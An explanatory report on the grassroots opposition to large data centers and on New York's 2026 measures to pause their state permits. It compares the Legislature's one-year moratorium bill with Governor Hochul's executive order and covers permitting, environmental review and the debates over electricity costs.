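# The grassroots backlash against data centers and New York's 2026 moratorium vote

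## What is a large data center, and who decides whether it is built?

On June 4, 2026, the New York Legislature passed a bill that would stop the state's environmental department from issuing permits to large new data centers for one year. Data centers are buildings full of computers that run artificial intelligence and most online services. Later that month, *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Nick Engelfried, Waging Nonviolence, 2026; also published by Truthdig as *The Data Center Backlash Uniting America*) described a nationwide grassroots movement against them as "growing — and winning" in both Republican and Democratic areas. Engelfried also reported that activists around the country saw the New York vote as a turning point. Both claims can now be tested against events since June.

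### What a data center does

A data center holds rows of servers (computers that do work for other computers over a network), data storage, networking equipment, and the machinery that powers and cools them. Card payments, streamed films, medical records and chatbot questions all pass through data centers. *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026), a report on Georgia's data center building boom, dates the first data centers to the early 1990s and lists four common types. Enterprise centers serve the business that owns them, colocation centers rent space to many businesses, and edge centers are compact sites close to their users. Hyperscale centers are the size of warehouses and draw most of the public concern.

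The labels for data center size are used loosely. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026), a policy research body in Albany, sets the threshold for a hyperscale center at 5,000 servers. The developer of a proposed site in Albany calls it an edge center, even though it would draw 180 megawatts, a very large load.

AI has made data centers larger. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips working on one calculation, often for weeks. The chips constantly exchange results, so builders want them close together. Each chip draws far more power than the processor in an ordinary server. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and removing the heat takes more power and often water. Once the model is in use, answering requests adds a further load that grows with the number of users. According to figures cited by Rogers and colleagues, US spending on data center construction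 rose from $1.8 billion in 2014 to $28.3 billion in 2024.

### Megawatts and homes

Developers and regulators usually measure a data center's size by the most power it can draw, in megawatts (MW). A megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. New York's bill applies to data centers of 20 MW or more. Governor Kathy Hochul's separate executive order of July 14, 2026, which paused some state permits, applies to those of 50 MW or more.

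Converting these figures into homes requires two assumptions. The first is that a data center, which rarely runs at full capacity, typically draws two-thirds of it, the share used in *Mapped* (Sergent, 2026), an Axios analysis of records from the market intelligence company Cleanview. The second is that an average American home uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or about 1.2 kilowatts averaged over the year's 8,760 hours. A 20 MW center at two-thirds load therefore draws about 13,300 kilowatts, as much as about 11,000 homes.

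| Most power it can draw | Typical draw, at two-thirds | Equivalent homes, at 1.2 kW each | Where the size comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 13,300 kW | about 11,000 | Threshold in New York's bill |
| 50 MW | 33,300 kW | about 28,000 | Threshold in the governor's order |
| 500 MW | 333,000 kW | about 278,000 | Scale of the largest New York proposals |

The comparison is based on energy use over a whole year. On a hot evening, a home can use several times its average, so the same megawatts would serve fewer homes.

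Sergent estimates that the average new data center uses as much electricity as 54,000 homes. By the same arithmetic, its capacity is about 97 MW, nearly five times the threshold in the bill and almost twice the one in the order. A 50 MW center typically covers at least 150,000 square feet, according to the law firm Cuddy & Feder's *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Near Massena, on New York's northern border, a developer has proposed 635 MW in three buildings with 316 diesel generators. The Rockefeller Institute notes that the smallest building would be about twice the size of the nearest Walmart.

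### How much the country is building

American data centers had 13,200 MW of operating capacity, according to Cleanview figures that Sergent reported in September 2026. The 250 data centers planned for future years would increase that more than sevenfold, enough to power at least two of every five American homes. But Sergent doubts that all of the more than 3,000 data centers on Cleanview's full list will be built. Developers have canceled 45 projects, and about 450 have no completion date.

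Figures on actual building are firmer, and they show growth. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reported data from the real estate firm CBRE showing that the primary markets had 10.9 GW of capacity in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4 percent vacant. Atlanta had overtaken Northern Virginia, long the industry's center, in construction. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* found that construction starts were still climbing despite the delays, cancellations and moratoriums in the news. The firm's *As Data Center Construction Plans Soar, U.S. Electric Utilities Race to Serve* valued the North American projects it tracks, most of them in the United States, at more than $5 trillion.

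### From land option to operation

A developer who wants to build, say, a 300 MW data center in upstate New York needs agreement from half a dozen parties. Residents play a different role with each one. The steps overlap, and their order varies.

The developer usually begins with an option on land, a private contract that gives it the right to buy a site at a set price before a set date. Residents have no part in this contract. *Data center developers descend on upstate New York* (French, 2025), published by E&E News, reported that shuttered coal plants, defunct factories and relatively cheap power have attracted developers upstate.

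The developer then talks with local officials and the utility, often under non-disclosure agreements. Developers want secrecy to keep rivals from learning their plans and landowners from raising their prices. Officials hold no hearing and make no formal decisions at this stage, but they may settle a good deal informally before the public hears of the project. According to Waging Nonviolence, the environmental campaigner Deeda Seed learned of Stratos, a huge project in Box Elder County, Utah, on a Saturday in April 2026. The county commissioners were due to vote on it that Monday.

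Residents get their first formal say during land use review. If local zoning does not allow a data center on the site, the developer needs a rezoning from an elected body, such as a town board, city council or county commission. The developer may also need a special use permit or site plan approval, often from an appointed planning board like the one reviewing the Massena project. Residents can speak at a hearing, but only board members vote. Some states let residents petition to put a rezoning on the ballot; elsewhere, their only vote comes at the next election.

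A public hearing does not give residents the power to block a project. After protests, the Box Elder commissioners postponed their decision by a week and moved the meeting to the fairgrounds, where about 1,100 people came. They still approved Stratos, and some said the law had left them little choice. That defense often has some merit. A board has wide freedom to refuse a rezoning, because rezoning is lawmaking, but it must decide on a permit under existing rules. For this reason alone, land already zoned for heavy industry is very valuable to a developer.

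Tax terms come next or at the same time. Thirty-six states have laws authorizing tax incentives for data centers, according to an industry survey that Rogers and colleagues cite. Where a state law sets the terms, residents get no say on the individual project. In New York, much of the bargaining goes through industrial development agencies, which are local public bodies with appointed boards. They can exempt a project from sales and mortgage taxes and replace its property tax with a negotiated payment. An agency must hold a public hearing before its board decides whether to grant a large package.

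Residents have less say over the power contract, which the utility and the developer negotiate using rates approved by state regulators. New York's governor appoints that state's regulators, the members of the Public Service Commission, while Georgia's are elected. The public can comment when regulators set rates, including any separate rates for very large users, but seldom on a particular customer's contract. Decisions about water are more local. According to Rogers and colleagues, data centers typically buy water from a municipal system, so a city or county has to decide whether its pipes and treatment plants can handle the demand.

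A large project also has to connect to the high-voltage grid. In New York, the grid's operator, the New York Independent System Operator, studies how each project would affect the system, and projects wait their turn in its interconnection queue. Engineers make this decision, and residents have no vote. By May 2026 the queue held nearly 12 GW of data center requests, more than 8 GW of which had arrived in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), which takes the figures from the governor's order. The sponsor's announcement of the June vote, New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, gave a lower total of 9,682 MW from 28 large data centers. Many of these projects will never be built. Even without a moratorium, a 300 MW proposal in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, was on hold in June because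 of a backlog at the grid operator. Elsewhere, some developers avoid the wait by building gas-fired power plants on their own land.

That choice makes the last set of approvals, state environmental permits, more important. In New York, the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) issues them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) explains that a project may need approvals covering wetlands, air, water or stormwater, depending on its site and design. For example, generators and on-site power plants may require air permits, and building across a marsh may require a wetlands permit. Many of these approvals are discretionary, meaning that officials can use judgment to refuse them or attach conditions. Residents can comment on major applications, and the department may hold a hearing. Both the bill and the governor's order act on these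 state permits, which come late in the process and which some projects may hardly need.

### New York's environmental review

The State Environmental Quality Review Act (SEQRA) applies to several of these steps. It requires state and local agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they fund or approve it. The law covers discretionary decisions, such as a town's rezoning or a state permit. *SEQR Basics* (2019), the New York Department of State's training slides for local officials, states that the review must be finished before a board changes a local law or decides on a site plan or special use permit.

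The agencies involved first choose a lead agency from among themselves. The lead agency then judges whether the project may do significant environmental harm. If not, it issues a negative declaration and the review ends. If so, the project needs an environmental impact statement. The developer may choose to write the draft, which the lead agency then checks. Under the rules, as reproduced in the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *State Environmental Quality Review* (2015), the public has at least 30 days to comment on the draft. A hearing is optional, and the lead agency considers public interest, among other factors, when deciding whether to hold one.

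An environmental impact statement that finds serious harm does not oblige an agency to reject the project. Before deciding, the agency must publish written findings that weigh environmental harm against social and economic considerations. To approve the project, it must certify that the chosen option avoids or minimizes the harm as far as practicable. No authority supervises this process. In an older introduction to the law, the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation wrote that there are no "SEQR Police", since each agency is responsible for its own compliance. In practice, the law is enforced through lawsuits.

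Reviews can be slow, but changes made with the state's 2026 budget limit how long they can take. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Amends Climate Act and SEQRA*, the limits are one year to decide whether a project may do significant harm and, when a permit application is involved, two more years to complete the statement. Extensions are possible.

A generic environmental impact statement applies the same procedure to a whole class of projects at once. The state rule, *Generic environmental impact statements* in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, lets agencies work from conceptual information and a few hypothetical scenarios, and directs them to set conditions for later projects. A generic statement can therefore impose stricter requirements on an industry while shortening review for developers who meet them. For example, a statement on data centers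 might assume recirculating cooling systems and cap noise at the property line. A later project that met every condition would need no further review under the act, but one that might harm a small aquifer the statement had not addressed would need a supplement.

The governor's order uses this tool. The Department of Public Service, the regulator's staff agency, must write a generic statement while DEC puts most incomplete applications on hold. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), the order bars project-by-project reviews in the meantime but does not affect local permits.

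### Moratoriums and bans

A moratorium is a temporary halt on permits or approvals, usually while officials write rules, whereas a ban has no end date. A six-month moratorium is easier on a developer than a ban because the developer can wait it out. It also gives a town time to write a noise ordinance without turning the industry away for good.

A local moratorium stops the approvals that a town, city or county controls within its borders. The town board of Lysander, near Syracuse, unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium in May 2026, at a meeting where more than 350 residents came to oppose a proposed 300 MW center. A moratorium may not cover the project that prompted it. Box Elder County passed a six-month moratorium on June 10, too late to affect the Stratos project.

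The Rockefeller Institute found that 14 states had considered a data center moratorium by June 2026. Bills in Georgia and South Carolina would forbid local governments to approve data centers, Oklahoma's would ban construction until November 2029, and Wisconsin's would bar data centers from operating until they met certain conditions. The minimum size covered ranged from 1 MW in Virginia to 100 MW in four other states. New York's bill, the State Assembly's *A. 11560*, is narrower. It forbids one state department to issue permits, but town boards could keep approving projects throughout the year.

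## What did the New York Legislature vote for in June 2026?

The bill that passed on June 4 combines a one-year pause with permanent rules. The pause would stop DEC from approving data centers of 20 MW or more. The rules would govern what large data centers pay for electricity and water, where their power comes from, what they owe the towns around them, and how their builders treat workers. The pause, which got most of the publicity, is the part the sponsors cut back before the vote.

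### From three years to one

Earlier in the session, Senators Liz Krueger and Kristen Gonzalez, both Democrats, introduced S9144, which proposed a much longer pause. It would have stopped permits for new data centers for at least three years and 90 days, according to Engadget's *New York lawmakers introduce bill that aims to halt data center development*. Assemblymember Anna Kelles sponsored the matching Assembly bill, A10141. The pause would have given DEC and the Public Service Commission time to study the industry's effects and issue any new rules they thought necessary before permits resumed.

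The Legislature also considered narrower bills. In March 2025, Gonzalez proposed a bill requiring annual energy reporting by data centers (BillTrack50, *NY S06394*). On May 18, 2026, the Assembly passed a bill that would make hyperscale centers offset their electricity demand by paying for household electrification (BillSponsor, *New York Assembly Bill 9297*). Campaigners for the three-year pause rallied at the Capitol in Albany that month.

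Late on Monday, June 1, Gonzalez and Assemblymember Didi Barrett, who chairs the Assembly's energy committee, introduced a single bill in place of many. The session was due to end that Thursday. New York's constitution generally requires a bill to sit in its final form for three legislative days before a vote, unless the governor waives the wait, so the sponsors had almost no time to spare. Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* (2026) noted that Democrats had acknowledged that they needed to address voters' concerns about data centers before the November election.

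Gonzalez's announcement, the New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Omnibus Data Centers Bill to Address Sustainability, Energy* (2026), lists six earlier Senate bills that went into the new one, including the Krueger moratorium and separate measures on utility costs, water and the grid. In a later account published by the New York State Assembly (2026), Kelles identified the Assembly's contributions as major concepts from three of her own bills, Barrett's framework for protecting ratepayers, and the host-community benefits from the bill that had passed in May. The labor provisions did not seem to come from any of them.

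The building trades unions and business groups opposed a construction pause of any length. RMS (2026), a lobbying firm that reports to clients on Albany, ranked the bill among the most heavily lobbied of the session and listed economic development organizations, local development agencies and labor groups among its opponents. In the floor debate recorded in the New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2026), Gonzalez acknowledged that the sponsors had cut the pause from three years to one in response to this opposition. She had wanted three years to give the agencies as much time as possible. She also attributed the bill's labor provisions, which include wage rules, to talks with the building trades, whose unions still opposed the bill after these changes.

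Supporters also lobbied for the bill. Gonzalez thanked Food & Water Watch, a national environmental group, and a coalition of environmental justice organizations for their work on it, and counted more than 69 memos of support. Advocates who had sought a three-year moratorium got one year, and Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the bill a compromise, as WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported.

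Gonzalez also defended the shorter pause on its merits. She argued that a year without state permits would not delay a project much, because projects already spend two to five years in the grid operator's interconnection queue. Her argument is persuasive for a project that has just joined the queue, because the two waits overlap. But a developer who has nearly finished the grid studies and needs only a state permit could lose the whole year.

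### What would stop for a year

The New York State Senate's *Responsible data center development act* (2026) never mentions artificial intelligence. It defines a data center as a site used for purposes such as computing, data processing or web hosting, with a peak demand of at least 1 MW. A "large" data center has a peak demand of at least 20 MW. Facilities at the same site count together if they have a common owner or operator. A developer therefore could not avoid the pause by dividing a campus into three 19 MW buildings, because the state would treat them as one 57 MW center. Research facilities that a public institution controls are exempt.

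Under the bill, DEC could not issue a large data center any "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval" for one year. This covers every kind of DEC approval, but not anything a developer needs from a town, a development agency or a utility. Food & Water Watch's *Gov. Hochul Must Sign One-Year AI/Crypto Data Center Moratorium Passed by Legislature* (2026) described the bill as a moratorium on construction, but a developer who needed nothing from DEC could keep building.

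The bill has two exemptions. DEC could still renew, modify, reissue or recertify an existing approval, and the pause would not apply to a large data center that had begun construction by the day the bill took effect. Gonzalez said that a center that already had its DEC permits could go ahead, which is consistent with the text, since the bill stops new approvals but doesn't cancel existing ones. But a developer who had a wetlands permit and still needed an air permit would have to wait, unless construction had started. The bill doesn't define the start of construction, so a developer who had cleared trees but poured no concrete might have to argue in court that the project was exempt.

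The year would begin when the bill became law, not on the day of the vote. The bill would not stop developers from filing applications during that year or DEC staff from reviewing them. Some permits could therefore be ready to issue soon after the pause ended.

### A study that would finish after the pause

DEC would have to write an environmental impact report on the whole industry in the state, working with the health department, the utility regulator's staff and the grid operator, among others. Gonzalez told the Senate that the state lacked even a list of its data centers. The report would start there, with the number, location, acreage and electric load of existing and proposed centers. It would then cover the following:

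- the sources of their electricity, and any discounts they receive on it
- the water they withdraw, evaporate and discharge, including its temperature
- greenhouse gases, air pollutants and electronic waste
- noise, measured at intervals from the property line out to half a mile
- the loss of prime farmland
- effects on disadvantaged communities and Indigenous nations within ten miles
- the public money and tax breaks that data centers have received

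DEC would publish a draft report, take comments for at least 120 days, and hold hearings in at least five of its nine regions. The final report, with recommendations for new laws and regulations, would be due 18 months after the bill became law.

The pause would end after 12 months. Senator Borrello, a Republican from western New York, asked how the state could pause for a year and wait a year and a half for its answers. Even the draft might not appear until the fourteenth month, because 120 days of comment must come before the 18-month deadline. DEC could finish early, but Senator Helming, another Republican, doubted that several agencies could do so much even in 18 months, and Gonzalez agreed that the schedule was aggressive. The findings could have shaped the first permits issued after the pause under the earlier three-year bill, but under this one DEC could be issuing permits for months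 before the Legislature saw any recommendations.

The report also differs from the generic environmental impact statement that the governor ordered in July. The bill does not connect the report to SEQRA, so it would not set conditions for later projects or shorten their reviews. Its effect would depend on what lawmakers and agencies did with it.

### Rules with no end date

The rest of the bill would stay in effect after the pause ends. Different sections apply to data centers of different sizes, and several cover centers that are already running.

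| Provision | Data centers covered | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Halt on DEC approvals | 20 MW or more | One year |
| Statewide impact report | All of 1 MW or more | Once, within 18 months |
| Local hearing before DEC approval | 20 MW or more | Permanent |
| Separate electricity, gas and water rate classes | 20 MW or more | Permanent; fully in place by June 1, 2030 |
| Energy efficiency goals | 1 MW or more | Permanent; first goals due within one year |
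| Renewable energy minimums | 5 MW or more | Permanent; from 2030 |
| Host-community benefits | New centers of 20 MW or more, and expansions that add at least 20 MW | Permanent |
| Wage, apprenticeship and US steel rules | Construction of centers of 5 MW or more | Permanent |

**Public meetings.** A company would have to hold and pay for an in-person hearing in a host community at least three months before DEC approved its large data center. Residents would get 30 days' notice, with details of the project's expected energy and water use and every public incentive it had won or applied for. This would address the secrecy of many early negotiations, but only at the state permit stage, when a town board may already have voted. The hearing section does not include the pause's exemption for renewals, so it is unclear whether an existing center would need a hearing to renew a permit.

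**Rate classes.** Utilities would have to put large data centers in their own rate class and charge that class the full cost of serving it. If a utility spent $50 million on a substation for a new data center, regulators might otherwise let it recover part of that money from households. Under the bill, the data center class would pay the full amount, plus the utility's profit on it. A yearly adjustment would also charge the class for any rise in the market price of power that data centers had caused. Their share of a price rise is much harder to calculate than the cost of a substation, because many things affect the price of power at once. Water suppliers would follow similar rules.

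If one company closed, the others might have to pay its share, because the class as a whole would bear these costs. The state could require insurance, bonds or other financial guarantees to cover such risks. The bill requires a utility to propose the new class the next time it seeks a rate change, and gives the state until June 2030 to put every class into full effect, though Gonzalez told senators that within the year companies would be "actually shouldering the costs of buildout."

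The state energy authority would set efficiency goals for data centers within a year, including goals for reusing waste heat, and revise them annually. Data centers already operating would have two years to comply. The bill's text applies the goals to every data center of 1 MW or more, as Gonzalez confirmed in the debate, although her announcements gave the threshold as 5 MW. This section of the bill contains no penalty for missing a goal.

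A center of 5 MW or more would also have to get at least one-third of its electricity from renewable sources starting in 2030, rising to two-thirds in 2035 and 90 percent in 2040. It could generate the power itself or buy it by contract, and an independent auditor would check the figures each year. A 300 MW center running at two-thirds of capacity uses about 1.75 million megawatt-hours a year, so it would need about 584,000 megawatt-hours from renewable sources in 2030 and almost 1.6 million in 2040. Another rule, with no starting year, would require as much on-site renewable generation as is feasible.

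Senator Weber, a Republican, asked why the bill did not count nuclear power, since the state's climate law calls for a zero-emission grid by 2040, not an all-renewable one. Gonzalez answered that in the first years two-thirds of a center's power could come from any source, even fossil fuels. That is correct for 2030 to 2034, but it does not answer Weber's objection for later years. By 2040, a center supplied entirely by a nuclear plant would break the rule even though its electricity emitted no carbon.

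Under the bill's host-community benefits provision, new large data centers would pay for heat pumps, solar panels and batteries in nearby homes, with priority for low- and moderate-income households. They would also pay for local infrastructure, such as broadband, drinking water systems and noise barriers, and for measures to prevent harm to local water. The bill does not set the amount. The Public Service Commission would have to open a proceeding within 90 days to determine it, considering the center's demand, the number of utility customers in the community and what residents asked for. The Long Island Power Authority would run an equivalent program in its own territory.

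**Wages and steel.** Builders of data centers of 5 MW or more would have to pay prevailing wages, the rates the state sets for each trade on public works, unless the project was covered by a labor agreement signed with the building trades before hiring began. Developers would also have to use apprentices and buy iron and steel made wholly or substantially in the United States.

### How much is waiting in the queue

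Published figures for the data center power requested in New York range from 9 to 12 GW, but they do not all measure the same thing. Gonzalez's June 5 announcement listed 9,682 MW for 28 large data centers, without dating the count. She rounded that figure to "over 9,000 megawatts" in the debate. The governor's order cited nearly 12 GW in data center requests as of May 2026.

Smaller projects cannot explain much of the difference, because filling a gap of over 2 GW would take more than 100 centers of under 20 MW each. The average size in the lower count is about 346 MW, 17 times the bill's threshold. The counts more likely date from different months or were made with different rules for inactive requests.

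A developer can ask to connect to the grid long before it has permits, customers or financing, so both totals are a much better guide to interest in New York than to future construction there.

### What the two sides argued

According to Newsday, Democratic leaders in both chambers presented the bill as a response to local governments and residents who felt overwhelmed. Barrett called it "both timely and common sense" (quoted in French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). Much of the Senate debate concerned electricity bills. Gonzalez warned that if the state did nothing, utilities would spread the cost of serving data centers across all ratepayers the next time they raised rates. Borrello replied that Northern Virginia had 550 data centers, against 120 to 140 in New York, and paid half as much per kilowatt-hour. He blamed New York's high prices on closed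 power plants and subsidies for wind and solar. His comparison shows that a place can have many data centers and cheap power, but not how much another 300 MW center would add to bills in New York, where the power plants, grid and rate rules are all different.

Senator Mattera, a Long Island Republican who came up through the building trades, was mainly concerned about jobs. He predicted that New York would lose tens of thousands of union jobs because of the pause and that companies would go to other states. Gonzalez countered that the companies would still want to build in New York a year later, because data centers respond faster to users who are nearby. But she also told the chamber that most ChatGPT answers already come from Virginia, which weakens her point because New Yorkers use it anyway. Distance matters even less for training a model, when no user is waiting for a reply. Her better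 argument was that one year is short compared with the time these projects spend waiting for the grid.

Both sides claimed to be defending local government. Borrello wanted communities to decide for themselves, and complained that the state would halt projects after local officials had worked to negotiate the best deal they could. A town could approve a data center during the pause and still be unable to get it built, for lack of a state permit. Mattera's broader claim, that the bill would supersede all local laws, was wrong. Towns would keep their zoning powers, and the text contains no general override.

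Democrats answered that towns were outmatched. Senator May gave the example of Lysander, a town of 23,000 in her district, where a proposed 300 MW center would use enough power for 15 towns of that size and an estimated twice as much water as the town uses now. She argued that no town board could be expected to work out where that power and water would come from. Senator Rivera, a Bronx Democrat, told Republicans that they were voting against their own constituents, since developers would build in rural districts and not in the Bronx or Queens.

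Mattera also suspected that one year would turn into several, and asked whether Gonzalez would propose another moratorium. She would not rule it out, saying it depended on the study. The New York Post's *NY set to pass one-year pause on data centers* (2026) described two precedents in the state. Former Governor Andrew Cuomo first halted natural gas fracking by executive order, and lawmakers later wrote the halt into state law. Hochul signed a moratorium on cryptocurrency mining in 2022. Still, the data center pause would expire by itself, and extending it would take another law.

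During the debate, Borrello alleged that enemies of the United States were funding the opposition to data centers, but he offered no evidence and named no organization. Senator Webb, a Democrat, cited "very toxic drinking water" in Georgia, Virginia and Tennessee without giving a source.

### The votes

The Assembly voted first and passed the bill 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. That article gives the Senate vote as 44 to 16. The roll call reproduced in *Enacts the responsible data center development act*, a page by the legislative tracker PRIA, shows 43 to 17, and TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* reports the same count. The 43 to 17 count is better supported, and the difference of one senator's vote did not affect the outcome.

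Newsday described the voting as largely along party lines. Most Republican senators voted no, but several appear to have supported the bill. Just before the data center debate, the Senate split 38 to 22 on an election bill, with all 22 Republicans opposed. If the same 60 senators voted on the data center bill, its 43 yes votes must have included at least five Republicans. In the Assembly, one Republican, Anil Beephan Jr., had cosponsored the bill.

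Governor Hochul had taken no part in the negotiations. Senator Walczyk, a Republican, noted that Hochul had promoted New York as a center for AI and asked whether her office had agreed to the bill. Gonzalez replied that she had negotiated it with her Senate colleagues, the leadership and the Assembly, and that the governor could seek changes once the bill reached her desk.

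## What did the governor do, and what is in force now?

The pause now in force in New York comes from Executive Order 62, which Governor Hochul signed on July 14, 2026. The Legislature had passed a separate bill in June, but it had not yet reached Hochul's desk on December 2, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026). No signature, veto or agreed amendment had been reported by December 5, so the bill's permanent rules on electricity rates, renewable power, host-community payments and wages are not yet in force.

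### What the order stops

The order directs DEC to set aside applications to build or expand data centers that can use 50 MW or more. It covers only discretionary permits, and only applications that DEC had not declared complete before July 14. DLA Piper notes that this includes applications filed later.

DEC declares an application complete when it contains what the staff need for a full review, before deciding whether to approve it. Under SEQRA, that point can come late, because the lead agency must first either find that the project will do no significant harm or accept a draft environmental impact statement as adequate. A developer who filed detailed plans in May but was still writing the draft statement in July is on hold.

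Local governments can still approve data centers. A town board may, for example, rezone farmland for a 300 MW center, and the law firm Foley & Lardner notes that a project needing no discretionary DEC permit can go ahead with local approvals alone. The Associated Press therefore overstated the order's reach when it reported that the order would stop all construction of large data centers for up to a year (ABC11, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026).

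The length of the pause is also uncertain. It lasts until the Department of Public Service submits a final generic environmental impact statement and its findings. Hochul has said this will take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, so the pause could be shorter or longer.

The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain kinds of research. The research exemption covers Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium.

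On costs and community benefits, the order mostly asks agencies to develop proposals. The Department of Public Service must consider ways to protect other customers, possibly including a "New York Grid Acceleration Fund". Data centers might have to pay for grid equipment in advance, cut their use when power is short, help buy new clean energy, and contribute to an insurance pool to cover costs left by failed projects. The order also calls for a working group on grid connections within 60 days.

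Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, had the same 60 days to write a guide for local governments that negotiate with developers. It has since published an outline, which the law firm Hodgson Russ covered in *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline*. The guide is meant to help towns bargain for benefits such as infrastructure, child care or direct payments. But it cannot require developers to agree, so a town with little bargaining power may still get few of these benefits.

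### How far the impact study has got

The study is at an early stage. The state is carrying it out within an existing case called Energize NY Development, in which the Public Service Commission is revising how very large users connect to the grid and who pays. According to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026), a FingerLakes1.com report, the commission issued a draft scope on September 17, which lists the subjects the environmental impact statement will cover. The commission also formally found that its proposed changes could do significant environmental harm, which requires a full statement.

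The public originally had until October 20 to comment. On October 16, Krueger, Kelles and 54 other legislators asked for a 120-day comment period and five public hearings, according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026). Kelles warned that questions left out of the final scope might never get proper scrutiny. They took both numbers from the bill, which would apply them to a finished draft report rather than a scope. The commission extended the deadline by roughly two weeks, to November 4, the day after the election.

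Environmental groups object to the draft's scope as well as the schedule. At a rally on October 28, advocates complained that the draft covered only the grid's ability to handle data centers, according to their press release, *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (readMedia, 2026). That is an exaggeration, because the draft lists water, air quality, noise, farmland, public health and disadvantaged communities, and covers both the construction and operation of data centers.

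Twenty-four groups made a better argument in a letter that Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, described in readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026). They asked the commission to study all the effects of data centers, not just those that follow from changing the connection rules. For example, if a 200 MW center would be built under either the old rules or the new ones, a study of the rule change might count none of its generator noise, while a study of data centers would count all of it. The groups also wanted defined roles for DEC and the health department, which know more about pollution than a utility regulator does.

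Another dispute is over where the power will come from. Earthjustice objected that speakers at the commission's October 28 technical conference had assumed fossil fuels would supply data centers until sometime between 2035 and 2040. On November 16 it asked for a second conference, on renewable power (readMedia, *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul*, 2026). The bill's renewable energy minimums would start in 2030, so a study that relied on the speakers' assumption would be little help in planning for them.

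*New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush* (2026), also from FingerLakes1.com, reported that the state was still reviewing data centers on December 1. Hochul had signed the order 20 weeks earlier. To finish within a year, the staff would have about seven more months to write a draft statement, take comments, hold the hearing the order requires, and complete the final statement and findings. That is possible, but it leaves little time for a second conference or a much wider scope. Developers were still preparing projects during the review. TeraWulf, which has proposed a data center in Lansing, in the Finger Lakes region, planned an open house on the project for December 1, according to the same report.

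### The September announcement

The safety and reporting requirements Hochul announced on September 21 apply to companies that develop the most advanced AI models. *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026) incorrectly describes them as requirements for data center developers and operators.

They come from the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), the act requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to a new state office within 72 hours, file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk, and register with the state. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal alert on the law's final text, likewise describes obligations for model developers, starting on January 1, 2027.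 Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) also covered the September event as news about AI oversight.

A company that builds a 300 MW data center and rents it out, but doesn't develop advanced models of its own, has none of these duties. The September announcement therefore did not change where, when or how anyone may build a data center in New York.

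### The bill and the order compared

*NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules* (French, 2026) described the order's moratorium as similar to the Legislature's but "slightly weaker". That is a fair description of the pause, but the order has no real equivalent of the bill's permanent rules.

| | The bill | The governor's order |
|---|---|---|
| Status on December 5, 2026 | Passed, awaiting the governor's decision | In force since July 14 |
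| Size covered by the pause | 20 MW or more | 50 MW or more |
| What DEC may not issue | Any new approval | Discretionary permits |
| Application already complete | Paused anyway | Not paused, if complete before July 14 |
| Construction already begun | Exempt | No exemption |
| Exempt facilities | Research facilities that a public research institution controls | Those mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research |
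| End of the pause | One year after the bill becomes law | When the impact statement and findings are final |
| Impact study | By DEC, due in 18 months | By the Department of Public Service, with no deadline |
| Cost of serving data centers | Separate rate classes required | Agency must consider ways to protect other customers |
| Host communities | Developers must fund benefits | State guide for negotiations |
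| Local approvals | Not paused | Not paused |

In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, Kelles welcomed the order but argued that centers below 50 MW can still do significant economic and environmental harm. She also noted that the bill's study would cover electronic waste, farmland and public health, which the order does not name. The commission's draft scope has since included farmland and public health.

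Hochul can change or withdraw an executive order without the Legislature's approval, but if the bill became law, ending its pause early would take another law.

### Five invented projects

To illustrate the differences, suppose each of the following projects needs a discretionary air permit from DEC for its backup generators, and Hochul signs the bill on December 31, 2026. The bill's pause would then run until the end of 2027.

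The order does not apply to a 30 MW center, so DEC can issue the permit today. The bill would stop DEC from doing so for a year, unless construction had begun by the day of signing. This gives the developer a good reason to get the permit and start work before Hochul decides. Foley & Lardner warns anyone designing a project to stay just below 50 MW that a later compromise could still bring in the 20 MW threshold.

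If DEC declared a 60 MW center's application complete on July 1, the order does not affect it, and staff can go on to a decision. The bill has no exception for complete applications, so the project would have to wait until the end of 2027 unless DEC issued the permit or construction began before the signing.

Both measures would delay a 200 MW center without a complete application. The order holds the application until the impact study is final, and the bill would forbid a permit before the end of 2027. If the study were finished in July 2027, the bill would add about five months to the wait. Meanwhile, the developer could seek a rezoning, a tax agreement and a grid connection. Because the average connection request is far above 50 MW, most of the power requested in New York would be for projects above both thresholds.

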